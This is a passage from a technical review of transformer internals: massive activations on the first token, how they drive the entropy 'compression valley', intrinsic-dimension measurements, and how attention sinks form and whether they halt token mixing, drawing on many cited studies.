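The massive activations always appear within the first 20% of depth, as Mix-Compress-Refine predicts, but they disappear much later than its 85% boundary. The cancellation comes at sublayer 62 of 64 in Llama 2 7B, at sublayers 70 and 72 of 72 in Qwen3 8B, and at the last sublayer in Llama 3 8B. It starts earliest in Qwen2.5 14B, at 94% of depth. If the end of the massive activations marked the start of the refinement phase, that phase would last only one or two layers in most of these models.

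The 85% boundary makes more sense as a stage in a slower process. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that the norms of content tokens begin to rise at 40% to 60% of depth. By the end of the model, the ratio of the BOS norm to the average content norm has fallen from above 1,000 to below 10. They call this norm equalisation and say it comes mainly from the growth in content norms, while the BOS norm levels off or falls but doesn't collapse completely.

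Gradual growth in the content norm and sudden cancellation of the BOS norm can both contribute to the fall in the BOS-to-content ratio. Suppose the BOS norm is 2,000 and the average content norm is 2. If the content norm grows gradually to 40 over the second half of the network, the ratio drops from 1,000 to 50. If a single late sublayer then cuts the BOS norm to 200, the ratio drops to 5. In Llama 3 8B, which both groups studied, any fall in the ratio before the last sublayer has to come mainly from growth in the content norm.

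The cancellation may also explain why the first token produces massive activations again in the last two layers, which Shi and colleagues noticed but did not explain. In Qwen3 8B, the MLPs of those two layers do the cancelling, and their outputs are as large as the values they remove. The late activations could therefore be these outputs removing the earlier massive activations.

Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance differently. All its token norms are high from the start, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute to the embedding layer. The BOS norm stays high, while the norms of the other tokens fall and then rise again in the late layers. Since the stream is additive, a content vector can shrink only if sublayers write outputs that partly oppose it. Gemma therefore creates the imbalance by shrinking all the content tokens, while other models do it by changing one token. The resulting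 ratio has the same effect on matrix-based entropy in both cases.

### When the pattern forms during training

Untrained models have no massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used only one prompt to examine Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters at nine points in training. They found that the BOS token's norm was already high by about step 1,000 of 143,000. The previous checkpoint they examined was step 1, so the pattern could have formed at any time in between.

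In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer of Pythia models of nine sizes, using at least 37 checkpoints per model and averaging over ten texts. In the middle layers, this ratio rose until training ended, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it usually peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. The basic pattern appears in the first 1% of training, but the contrast between the middle layers and those at the two ends keeps growing.

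The highest ratio also depends on model size. At the end of training, it was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 at 12 billion. The smallest model's ratio was far below the usual threshold of 1,000, although its activations show a similar spike in the middle layers.

### What norm equalisation might be for

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest three purposes for norm equalisation, which they present as beliefs and don't test separately. One is to make the BOS token less dominant, so that content tokens can influence the residual stream and receive updates specific to them. The difficulty is that each token has its own vector in the stream and, as Chen and colleagues point out, a massive token such as BOS affects the others only through its keys and values, which the model computes from the normalised vector. Vectors with norms of 1,000 and 10,000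 that point in the same direction therefore give the same key and value. Reducing the BOS norm helps the content tokens only if it also changes the direction of the BOS vector before the last attention sublayer. In Llama 3 8B, the final cancellation comes after that sublayer, so it can't affect any other token. Longer content vectors don't obviously help either, since a given update turns a long vector less than a short one.

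The proposal also links equalisation to the sharp attention patterns of the late layers. It suggests that as the token vectors spread over more directions, the features written by the late attention heads could remain distinct. The sharp patterns appear as the norms converge, which is consistent with this idea. But matrix-based entropy rises when one long vector stops dominating the calculation, even if the content vectors keep the same directions, so its recovery is weak evidence that those vectors have more room for new features.

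The remaining suggestion is that smaller and more similar norms might make the unembedding step more numerically stable. Chen and colleagues note that very large values widen the range a low-precision number format has to cover, which leaves fewer distinct levels for ordinary values. But this problem also exists throughout the middle layers, where the model keeps the massive values anyway. The final normalisation already gives every vector a standard length before the unembedding.

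An experiment with two residual streams also counts somewhat against the stability argument. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters in which sublayers could freely write to and erase from one stream, while the unembedding read only a second, protected stream. The models rebuilt the first-token outlier in the protected stream and reached the same loss as the comparison models. If large values seriously interfered with the unembedding, training should have kept them out of the protected stream.

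Normalisation may provide a simpler reason for the late cancellation, though none of these experiments tests it. A token with massive activations has nearly the same normalised vector whatever word it represents. If the huge values remained at the end, a model without a BOS token, such as Qwen3 4B, would make almost the same prediction after any opening word. Cancelling them lets the smaller coordinates, which still differ from word to word, determine the prediction.

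## Compression in the middle layers: what the entropy measure shows

From the early layers until close to the end, the BOS token's vector is far longer than all the others. Matrix-based entropy weights each token by its squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this one vector can therefore account for nearly all of the compression valley, the fall and later recovery of entropy across the middle layers. Their theorem does not establish whether the content tokens (all tokens except BOS) become more alike.

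### How one long vector lowers the entropy

In the matrix X of a text's token vectors, let x₀ be the row for the BOS token. Three quantities describe how x₀ relates to the other rows:

M = ‖x₀‖²

R = Σ ‖xᵢ‖², summed over all the other tokens

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀

The alignment α is 0 if all the other tokens are perpendicular to BOS, and 1 if they all lie along the same line as BOS.

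Now project every row of X onto a single direction, square the projected lengths and add them up. The largest total that any direction can give is σ₁², the top squared singular value. The direction of x₀ gives one such total, to which BOS contributes its full squared length M and every other token contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ. The largest total must be at least as big, so

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

All the squared singular values together add up to M + R. Dividing by that sum, and writing c for M/R, gives a lower limit on the anisotropy p₁, which is the top direction's share of the total:

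p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + α)/(c + 1)

The limit on entropy takes one more step. For a given top share, the entropy is highest when the other r − 1 directions split the remainder equally, where r is the rank of X. This maximum falls as the top share rises from 1/r to 1. If p is at least 1/r, putting p in place of the true share p₁ can therefore only raise the maximum, and

H(X) ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

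Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't state the condition on p, but it is easily met wherever one token has a massive activation. As c grows, p approaches 1 and the upper bound on the entropy approaches 0, whatever the value of α.

### A worked example

Suppose the BOS vector has a norm of 1,000 and 100 content tokens each have a norm of 10, with all 101 vectors perpendicular to one another. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 10,000, c is 100 and α is 0, so p is 100/101, or about 0.99. The entropy is about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible 4.6. So e^H, a rough count of the directions in use, is about 1.1, although the content tokens alone occupy 100. Deleting the BOS row raises the entropy to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

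In the opposite case, a text's content tokens all point the same way, still perpendicular to BOS. These tokens really have collapsed, but the entropy of the full matrix is 0.06, almost the same as in the previous case. The next table gives both cases for two lengths of the BOS vector.

| Content tokens | BOS norm | Entropy with BOS | Entropy without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 perpendicular directions | 1,000 | 0.10 | 4.61 |
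| One shared direction | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 100 perpendicular directions | 100 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| One shared direction | 100 | 0.69 | 0 |

With a BOS norm of 1,000, the entropy of the full matrix is close to zero whether the content tokens are as varied as possible or all identical. When the BOS norm falls to 100, the entropy of the varied text rises from 0.10 to 3.00, even though its content tokens are unchanged. A single vector that grows and then shrinks can therefore produce both the fall in entropy and the later rise.

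The depth of the valley also depends on the text's length, because R grows with every token added. With 4,000 perpendicular content tokens and a BOS vector 100 times as long as each of them, c is only 2.5. The entropy is then 36% of its maximum, compared with 2% for the text of 100 tokens. Some texts contain more than one massive token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that n such tokens would compress the matrix towards at most n directions instead of one, which still keeps the entropy low.

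Averaging doesn't necessarily remove the problem. The dataset entropy of Skean and colleagues compares the average token vectors of many texts. If the average in the example includes BOS, the BOS vector contributes a length of 9.9 and the content tokens together contribute about 1. Since the BOS vector is the same in every text, the averages of unrelated texts would point in almost the same direction.

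### Measurements on real models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B) on the 7,500 training examples of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. At each layer, they recorded the BOS norm, the sink rate and the matrix-based entropy. Their figures plot normalised entropy, which is the entropy divided by log r. It runs from 0 to 1, although they call the values "bits" in the text. On this scale, the worked example with 100 varied tokens scores 0.02.

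Where the BOS norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the normalised entropy dropped below 0.5 and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. The curves for all three quantities looked much the same on 5,000 examples each of computer code, web prose and harder maths problems. The same pattern appeared in single-prompt tests on three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the agreement by standardising each curve and correlating the changes from one layer to the next. Across models, the correlation between BOS norm and entropy was −0.9 ± 0.18, and that between BOS norm and the sink rate one layer later was 0.58 ± 0.25. Llama 3 8B was an extreme outlier. Its BOS norm is very large in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate, and including it weakened the average and widened the spread.

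The stronger correlation, between BOS norm and entropy, is less surprising because both come from the same matrix, and the theorem guarantees low entropy once the norm is large enough. The correlation of 0.58 is more informative because it involves attention weights, which are a separate quantity. It is also low enough that other factors could influence the sinks.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) tests whether spectral entropy and related measures of the token vectors help predict that an attention sink is about to form. Adding these measures to a prediction based on current attention raised average precision, a ranking score between 0 and 1, by 0.085. For individual prompts, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink. The geometry of the vectors therefore starts to change before attention does, although a gradual increase in the length of the first token's vector could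 produce the same signal.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also compared the theoretical limits with measured values in Pythia 410M, averaging over 100 texts. The limits were loose in the early layers and almost exact in the middle ones. The entropy limit assumes that everything outside the top direction is spread perfectly evenly, but when p is near 1, the content tokens hold so little of the total squared length that their arrangement barely affects the entropy. In the worked example, it makes a difference of less than 0.05 nats. The close match in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the content tokens are varied.

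Preventing the massive activation in Llama 3 8B gives better evidence that it causes the compression. When the first layer's MLP was stopped from writing to the BOS token, normalised entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1, was 0 at every depth. In models that build up the massive activation in stages, removing one stage weakened the compression and removing all of them eliminated it.

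Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran a gentler test on Pythia 410M, capping the largest value in the massive vector at a series of limits. Lower caps raised the entropy and generally produced fewer sinks, though the effect on sinks was less predictable. They also mention models in which the sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered. The massive activation clearly causes the low entropy but is less consistently linked to the sinks.

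### The information-bottleneck reading

Before this explanation appeared, Skean and colleagues had interpreted the valley as an information bottleneck. The idea comes from information theory. A good internal representation Z of an input X keeps what helps to predict a target Y and discards the rest, which amounts to minimising

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. On this reading, the middle layers filter out noise and redundant detail, and the late layers expand what is left into a prediction.

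However, mutual information and matrix-based entropy are different quantities. In the worked example where the BOS token has a norm of 10, like the other tokens, multiplying the BOS vector by 100 lowers the entropy from 4.6 nats to 0.10. This loses no information, because dividing the vector by 100 restores the original matrix. A fall in matrix-based entropy is therefore compatible with a bottleneck but doesn't demonstrate one.

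Skean and colleagues compare different architectures and conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the earlier ones, causes the compression. In Pythia 410M, a decoder-only model, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and then rises again. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, it stays high throughout. Entropy also dips in the middle layers of AIM, an image model that predicts each patch of a picture from the patches before it, but four image models trained in other ways don't share this pattern.

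Mamba, one of the models in the same study, counts against this conclusion. It also learns to predict the next token, but it processes text through a running state instead of attention, and its entropy curve is much flatter than Pythia's. Autoregressive training alone is apparently not enough to produce a curve like Pythia's. Pythia also differs from BERT in having a causal mask, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the training objective.

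Several of their other findings are what one would expect if a single long vector caused the valley:

- **Model size.** The valley deepens as Pythia models grow from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the massive activations of Pythia models also grow with size.
- **Training.** Entropy in Pythia 410M's middle layers falls steadily over the course of training, while the largest activations in the middle layers of Pythia models keep growing relative to the median.
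- **Sublayers.** When Skean and colleagues measured entropy after each step inside a layer, the outputs of attention and of the MLP showed only mild compression. The sharp drop appeared once the model had added these outputs to the residual stream.

The massive activation can explain the sublayer result. The residual stream already contains it, while Sun and colleagues found that the middle sublayers write far smaller values. The sublayer outputs therefore have no dominant row, but their sum with the stream does. Skean and colleagues suggest that residual connections act as a noise filter, but addition doesn't filter anything out of the stream.

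An experiment with repeated tokens seems to support the bottleneck more strongly. As Skean and colleagues raised the share of repeated tokens in a prompt, entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M fell sharply, which they attribute to the model detecting and discarding the repetition. But the result is trivial in the extreme case, where a text consists of one token repeated. Every token then starts with the same vector, and Pythia's RoPE affects only the attention weights. Any weighted average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so all the rows stay identical and the entropy is 0 at every layer. Partial repetition is harder to interpret because it changes the variety of the content tokens and possibly their norms.

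Skean and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, keeps a higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5. They take this to mean that the math model preserves more context. But a smaller massive activation would also raise the entropy.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues replace the explanation for the valley but keep part of the bottleneck interpretation. They describe a few dominant directions that preserve the high-level context of a text while redundancies disappear. Their theorem makes this hard to accept, because the dominant direction in the middle layers is that of the BOS vector, which is the same for every text and so can't hold the context of a particular one. If the middle layers preserve a summary of the context, it must be in the content tokens, whose geometry has almost no effect on the entropy.

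Shi and colleagues also describe the nearly constant direction of the first token as a collapse of representations into a low-dimensional subspace. In Qwen3 4B, which has no BOS token, different opening words end up with similar vectors, so there is a real loss of variety. But this collapse occurs at one position across many texts, and the tokens within a text may still differ from one another as much as before.

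Skean and colleagues link the middle-layer valley in entropy to good performance on embedding tasks, but *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that embeddings are not best at the point of lowest entropy.

### Intrinsic dimension, a measure that one long vector can't dominate

Other research measures the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them locally. For example, a curved line through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the room has three dimensions.

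Most of these studies estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the volume within a distance r of a point grows in proportion to rᵈ. If points are spread evenly, the distance needed to include twice as many neighbours is therefore about 2^(1/d) times as large. This factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator (GRIDE) calculates ratios of neighbour distances for all the points, such as the distance to the fourth neighbour divided by the distance to the second, and finds the d that makes these ratios most probable.

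In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension in five 32-layer models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They cut 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed corpus, and kept only the last token's vector from each, so the BOS token never entered the calculation. In four of the models, intrinsic dimension had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or from about 20% to 63% of depth. In OPT 6.7B, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. A smaller second peak usually followed near the end.

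This high-dimensional phase lies almost entirely inside the stretch from 20% to 85% that Mix-Compress-Refine calls compression. It depends on training and on coherent text, since the peak was absent in an untrained Pythia and dimension stayed low at every layer when the models received text with shuffled words. Across combinations of model and corpus, an earlier peak was associated with better next-token prediction (the rank correlation between the peak's onset and average prediction error was 0.65).

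Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer to test what the vectors contained. Accuracy at recovering sentence length began to fall sharply at about the start of the peak in dimension. Accuracy at detecting scrambled word order or an out-of-place word reached its highest level, or close to it, within the peak and then stayed fairly constant. The information-bottleneck theory predicts this sort of change, in which surface detail becomes harder to recover and abstract information easier. But the change happens while the dimension of the vectors is high, so discarding detail evidently doesn't require squeezing them into fewer dimensions.

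The finding that meaning emerges at the peak contradicts an earlier result. In 2023 Valeriani and colleagues studied intrinsic dimension mainly in image and protein models, with a preliminary analysis of one language model. They found an early peak followed by a valley, and placed the important semantic information in the valley. Cheng and colleagues suggest that different methods may explain part of the disagreement, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the tokens of each sequence and tested for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The evidence for meaning at the peak is broader, covering five language models and three corpora. Both studies found that dimension rises early in the network before it falls.

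Using the last token of many texts avoids BOS, but prompt entropy concerns the tokens within a single text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) took 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens and estimated the intrinsic dimension of all the tokens within each one. Dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, and two other estimators gave similar results.

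Llama 3 8B has a normalised entropy of about 0.02 where the BOS token dominates, while the intrinsic dimension of the same kind of point cloud rises and peaks. The measures differ because entropy weights each token vector by its squared length, so one that is 100 times as long as another has 10,000 times the weight. The intrinsic dimension calculation uses distances between nearest neighbours, and the long vector is just one of 1,024 points. It is too far from the content tokens to be among their nearest neighbours, so it doesn't change their distance ratios.

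Even without a BOS token, the measures could disagree, because entropy describes the whole cloud relative to the origin, while intrinsic dimension describes small neighbourhoods. A thin curve that winds through 100 perpendicular directions has high entropy but an intrinsic dimension of 1. A small ten-dimensional cloud far from the origin has an intrinsic dimension of 10 but an entropy near 0, because its vectors point in nearly the same direction. High intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't prove that the content tokens have high entropy, but it does rule out a collapse in which they all become near-copies of a few vectors.

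The effect of shuffling text depends on which points are measured. Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the dimension, while Viswanathan and colleagues found that it raised the peak. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that tokens in a coherent text share a subject, which ties their vectors together and lowers the dimension within the text. The last tokens of many unrelated texts have no such connection, and their dimension reflects the range of structure and meaning that the model can represent. Coherent text is in this sense more compressed than shuffled text, but this comparison between texts doesn't mean that dimension falls from the early layers to the middle ones.

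*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) extended the last-token method to 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. Dimension rose, peaked and then fell, most clearly in the MLP outputs and more gradually in the residual stream. For most models, the peak was near the depth where the logit lens began to give a confident answer. The later decline could be a real compression as the model settles on one of a few options. If so, this compression comes after the peak, whereas the entropy falls as soon as the massive activation appears.

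### The content tokens on their own

The most direct test would be to delete the BOS row from X at every layer and recalculate the entropy. If the valley disappeared, the BOS vector alone would explain it. If a shallower valley remained, its depth would measure how much the content tokens are compressed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report this calculation, although it needs only vectors they had already collected.

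Their ablation comes closest to measuring the content tokens alone. With its massive activation removed, the BOS token's vector in Llama 3 8B is at most twice as long as the others. In a 200-token text where the other vectors are equally long, it would hold no more than 2% of the total squared length, so the normalised entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 mostly describes the content tokens. For a matrix of rank 200, a value of 0.45 corresponds to about 11 directions by the e^H count. The content tokens in the altered model are therefore far from collapsed, but also far from evenly spread. This estimate is uncertain because the ablation also removes the attention sinks, which may change the content vectors themselves.

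Some evidence suggests that the content tokens do become more alike in one respect. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that after the layer where the sink appears, the cosine similarity between the sink token and the other tokens tends to rise with depth, by amounts that vary between models. The sink token's direction hardly changes, so the other tokens must be turning towards it, which means that α in the theorem is rising. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that αR stays small compared with M, but we can infer little about α from this, because R itself is tiny compared with M.

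A larger α would compress the content tokens even with the BOS row deleted. Their projections onto the BOS direction account for αR of their total squared length R, so at least a share α lies along one direction. If every content token had a cosine of 0.5 with BOS, that share would be a quarter. The tokens could share this component and still have high intrinsic dimension, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged. However, an alignment that grows steadily with depth would not by itself make the entropy fall and then recover before the end.

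Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, tested how much width the middle layers need by training models whose middle layers read and write fewer coordinates than the early and late ones. In their 2-billion-parameter model, the narrowest layer is three-quarters of the way up and uses 480 coordinates, compared with 1,600 in every layer of an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. The narrowed model reached a slightly lower loss, 2.726 against 2.751. At 500 million parameters, the narrowed shape also did better than one that was widest in the middle.

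Wu and colleagues connect the improvement to the compression valley. Normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle of the ordinary model but stayed higher in the narrowed one, and they interpret this as the narrowed model avoiding a collapse in capacity. They don't mention leaving out the first token when they measured entropy, so the difference may only be due to a smaller massive activation in the narrowed model.

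Their count of MLP activity avoids this problem. They measured how often each hidden unit's activation exceeded a threshold across about 250,000 tokens, so a long vector counted no more than a short one. The narrowed model used its units more evenly, which suggests that the ordinary model leaves some of its middle-layer capacity unused. But unused capacity in the sublayers is not the same as compressed token vectors. In the narrowed model, the coordinates that a middle layer doesn't use bypass it unchanged, and later layers can still use them.

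## Attention sinks and whether the middle layers stop mixing tokens

According to Mix-Compress-Refine, attention sinks also largely stop the middle layers from passing information between tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe this phase as a switch that shuts off mixing. A sink can turn off a single head, but it is much less clear that sinks turn off mixing across the middle layers.

### How a sink turns a head off

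Softmax makes an attention head's weights add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when the text doesn't contain the pattern it detects. If it spread its attention over the content tokens, it would add an irrelevant average of their value vectors to the residual stream.

A token with a value vector close to zero solves this problem. Suppose each content token's value vector has a length of 10 and that of BOS has a length of 0.1. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on BOS, its output can't be longer than 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6. Without the sink, the output could be as long as 10. Because such a head barely changes the residual stream, researchers call it an approximate no-op, meaning an operation with almost no effect.

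Attention to the BOS token turns a head off only if that token's value vector is small. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore recommends identifying sinks by high attention combined with a low value norm, whereas the sink rate ignores the value norm. It adds that punctuation marks can also act as sinks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tried a measure that makes no assumption about which token is the sink. They average each column of the attention matrix to get the share cⱼ of all attention that token j receives, and then compute

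concentration = 1 − H(c) / log T

The result is 1 if a single token receives all the attention and 0 if every token receives the same amount. In Pythia 410M, this measure revealed one head with a sink other than BOS, so the usual sink rate misses few sinks in that model.

A short value vector can still affect the output, because the head multiplies it by a large weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens are short and tend to point against those of content tokens. In the example above, an opposed BOS vector would cancel 0.095 of the 0.5 that the content tokens contribute. Setting the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned the weakest head outputs to the usual direction of content values. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information. This makes the no-op more complete, because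 the sink cancels part of what the head would still mix in from the content tokens.

Researchers also disagree about what the sink is for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations. The sink may be a null position for heads with nothing to attend to, or a staging area where the model stores information for later. A full stop in the middle of a text could store information about that text because it can attend to the words before it, but a BOS token can't because its vectors are the same in every text.

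### How normalisation makes the sink easy to find

For a sink to work, the queries of very different tokens must all strongly match the same key. If 100 other tokens have equal scores, BOS must score about 7.6 higher than each of them to receive 95% of the attention. With 10,000 other tokens, the gap must be about 12.2.

Sun and colleagues explain how normalisation helps. Take a BOS vector with 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 2,000, another is 1,000 and the rest have a size of 1. Its norm is about 2,237. After RMSNorm, the two large coordinates become 57.2 and 28.6, while each of the others is only about 0.03. The head multiplies this vector by its key matrix, W_K, which gives

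key ≈ 57.2 · (row a of W_K) + 28.6 · (row b of W_K)

where a and b are the positions of the large coordinates. Neither term depends on the text, so training can shape the queries to match a fixed target. Shi and colleagues find that the massive token's vector also stays largely the same from layer to layer, so all the middle layers receive nearly the same input at this position.

The value vector is the same sum, but with rows of the value matrix instead of rows of W_K. If the two terms in this sum nearly cancel, the token has a key that queries can easily match and a value close to zero.

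Not every head uses the sink. Sun and colleagues found that in a typical sink head, the queries of content tokens lay closer to the BOS key than to the keys of other content tokens. In a typical head without a sink, the queries were about equally far from both. The sink keys usually occupied only one or two dimensions, which suggests that larger heads have more room to keep them separate from the content keys.

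Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models with heads of different sizes. They kept the total number of attention coordinates at 4,096, so models with larger heads had fewer heads. The sink rate rose from 11% with 8-dimensional heads to 46% with 128-dimensional heads and 52% with 256-dimensional heads. This increase fits their explanation, but the change in the number of heads may also have contributed.

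### Which comes first, the massive activation or the sink?

If the massive activation creates the key, it should appear no later than the sink. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared the layers where the largest BOS coordinate and attention to BOS each increase most. The massive activation appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia 410M. In Llama 3 8B, both appeared at the same layer.

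Li then tested whether the sink depends on the massive activation by holding the three most extreme coordinates of the residual stream, at every layer, at either zero or that layer's median for them.

| Model | Lead of the massive activation | Average attention to BOS | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 layers | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 1 layer | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
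| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

The sink vanished in Llama but survived in the other two models, even though the massive activation precedes the sink in those two. In Llama, the attention that had gone to the sink spread across many tokens rather than moving to the current or previous one. The average row entropy rose from 1.37 to 3.84, equivalent to an even spread over about 47 tokens instead of 4. When three random coordinates were held fixed instead, the loss rose by at most 0.18 in any model.

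Li links the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and applies RoPE to each entire query and key, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, an older normalisation. Comparing three models can't establish this, because they also differ in size and training. GPT-2 has a learned vector for the first position too, which might be enough to identify the sink.

The Pythia result is harder to explain because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that capping the massive activation in the same model generally weakened its sinks, though not predictably. Li's test changed only three coordinates, so others may have been enough to maintain the sink. The test also used only eight sequences.

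The order across layers also doesn't settle which phenomenon develops first during training. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that sinks concentrate the training signal on one token and that massive activations are a response to this. The gradient that reaches the BOS value vector is

gradient = Σᵢ αᵢ₁ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at the head's output for token i. If each token in a 1,000-token text gives BOS 0.7 of its attention, the weights in this sum add up to 700. The other 999 tokens share the remaining 300, or about 0.3 each.

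A massive activation would reduce the resulting gradients on the residual stream, because RMSNorm scales gradients down in proportion to the length of its input vector. A sink could therefore appear first in training and lead to a massive activation, which would then make the sink's key more stable. The Pythia checkpoints that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined are too far apart to show which came first.

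### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues adopt an earlier argument that attention sinks guard against rank collapse by reducing how much each layer averages tokens together. In a stack of 20 layers with residual connections, two content tokens keep only 0.3% of their relative difference if each layer adds to each token the full average of the tokens it can attend to. They keep 62% if a sink with a value of zero takes 95% of the attention.

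The sink's attention pattern wouldn't provide this protection by itself. Li multiplied the attention matrices of GPT-2's 12 layers, averaged over heads, to see what attention would do without residual connections, value matrices or MLPs. At most 0.05% of the tokens' differences from the first token survived. Li then shuffled the weights within each row, which keeps the row's entropy but scatters the sink, and the differences faded more slowly. They fade faster with the sink intact because tokens that all copy BOS become identical in a single step. When Li averaged each attention matrix with the identity matrix to imitate a residual connection, up to 41% of the differences survived.

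A sink therefore also needs a way to stop BOS from mixing into all the other tokens. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that massive activations limit this mixing, while sinks limit mixing among the ordinary tokens. Normalisation could explain the effect of massive activations, because it leaves only a few coordinates of the sink token for the value matrix to cancel.

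An intervention supports this division of labour. When the experimenters suppressed massive activations completely, they could restore the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, provided that something else stops the sink token from adding its own content. This result weakens the claim that massive activations directly cause sinks. It is also compatible with the MLP ablation in Llama 3 8B, which removed the massive activation but did not set the value vector to zero.

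Experiments with text length are evidence against over-mixing as the main reason for sinks. If it were the main reason, models trained for long contexts should need sinks at least as much as others, because a longer text gives each token more vectors to average. Sun and colleagues varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. When all positions up to 4,096 counted, the sink rate was 46%. When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted, the sink rate fell to 13%, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 10.1. When only positions from 2,048 to 4,096 counted, the sink rate was 1.2%, though perplexity rose to 10.6.

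Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. They observed that sink heads give most of their other attention to nearby tokens, and suggest that the sink lets such a head ignore distant text when it isn't useful. This would also limit mixing, but to improve local predictions rather than to prevent collapse, as in the over-mixing argument. Sinks may do both in models that have them. However, the models with few sinks did not collapse, and gated attention removes most sinks with almost no downside, so deep transformers evidently have other ways to keep their tokens distinct.

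### Heads that switch on and off

A head that attends mostly to BOS on one text may be important on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* first showed this in transformers with one to three layers, trained on a toy task that combines word-pair statistics with copying. Some heads became sinks on one kind of input and stayed active on another. Many heads in Llama and OLMo showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the formation of sinks to mutual reinforcement during training. Plausibly, heavy attention to a token creates pressure to shrink its value vector, and the smaller vector lets the head attend to that token with less effect on its output.

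A head can also switch away from BOS partway through a text. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. On ordinary text, Li found that three induction heads in GPT-2 gave BOS 79% to 97% of their attention. Li then gave the models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Induction heads still attended to BOS during the first copy, but during the second they directed 84% to 93% of their attention to the matching place in the first. Heads with stronger induction behaviour also changed more in all three models, though this relationship was weakest in Llama.

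The sink rate can't show whether a head's attention to BOS changes within a text. If a head gives BOS 90% of its attention in the first half of a text and 10% in the second, its sink score is 0.5. It counts as a sink at the usual threshold of 0.3, although it copies information throughout the second half. Even a sink rate of 1 means only that each head gives BOS at least 30% of its attention on average.

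Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that sink strength in the middle layers varied across the web prompts they compared. They interpret this to mean that the model limits mixing by default and adjusts the amount to the prompt. This is a weaker claim than their description of mixing as "halted".

### How much information still moves in the middle layers

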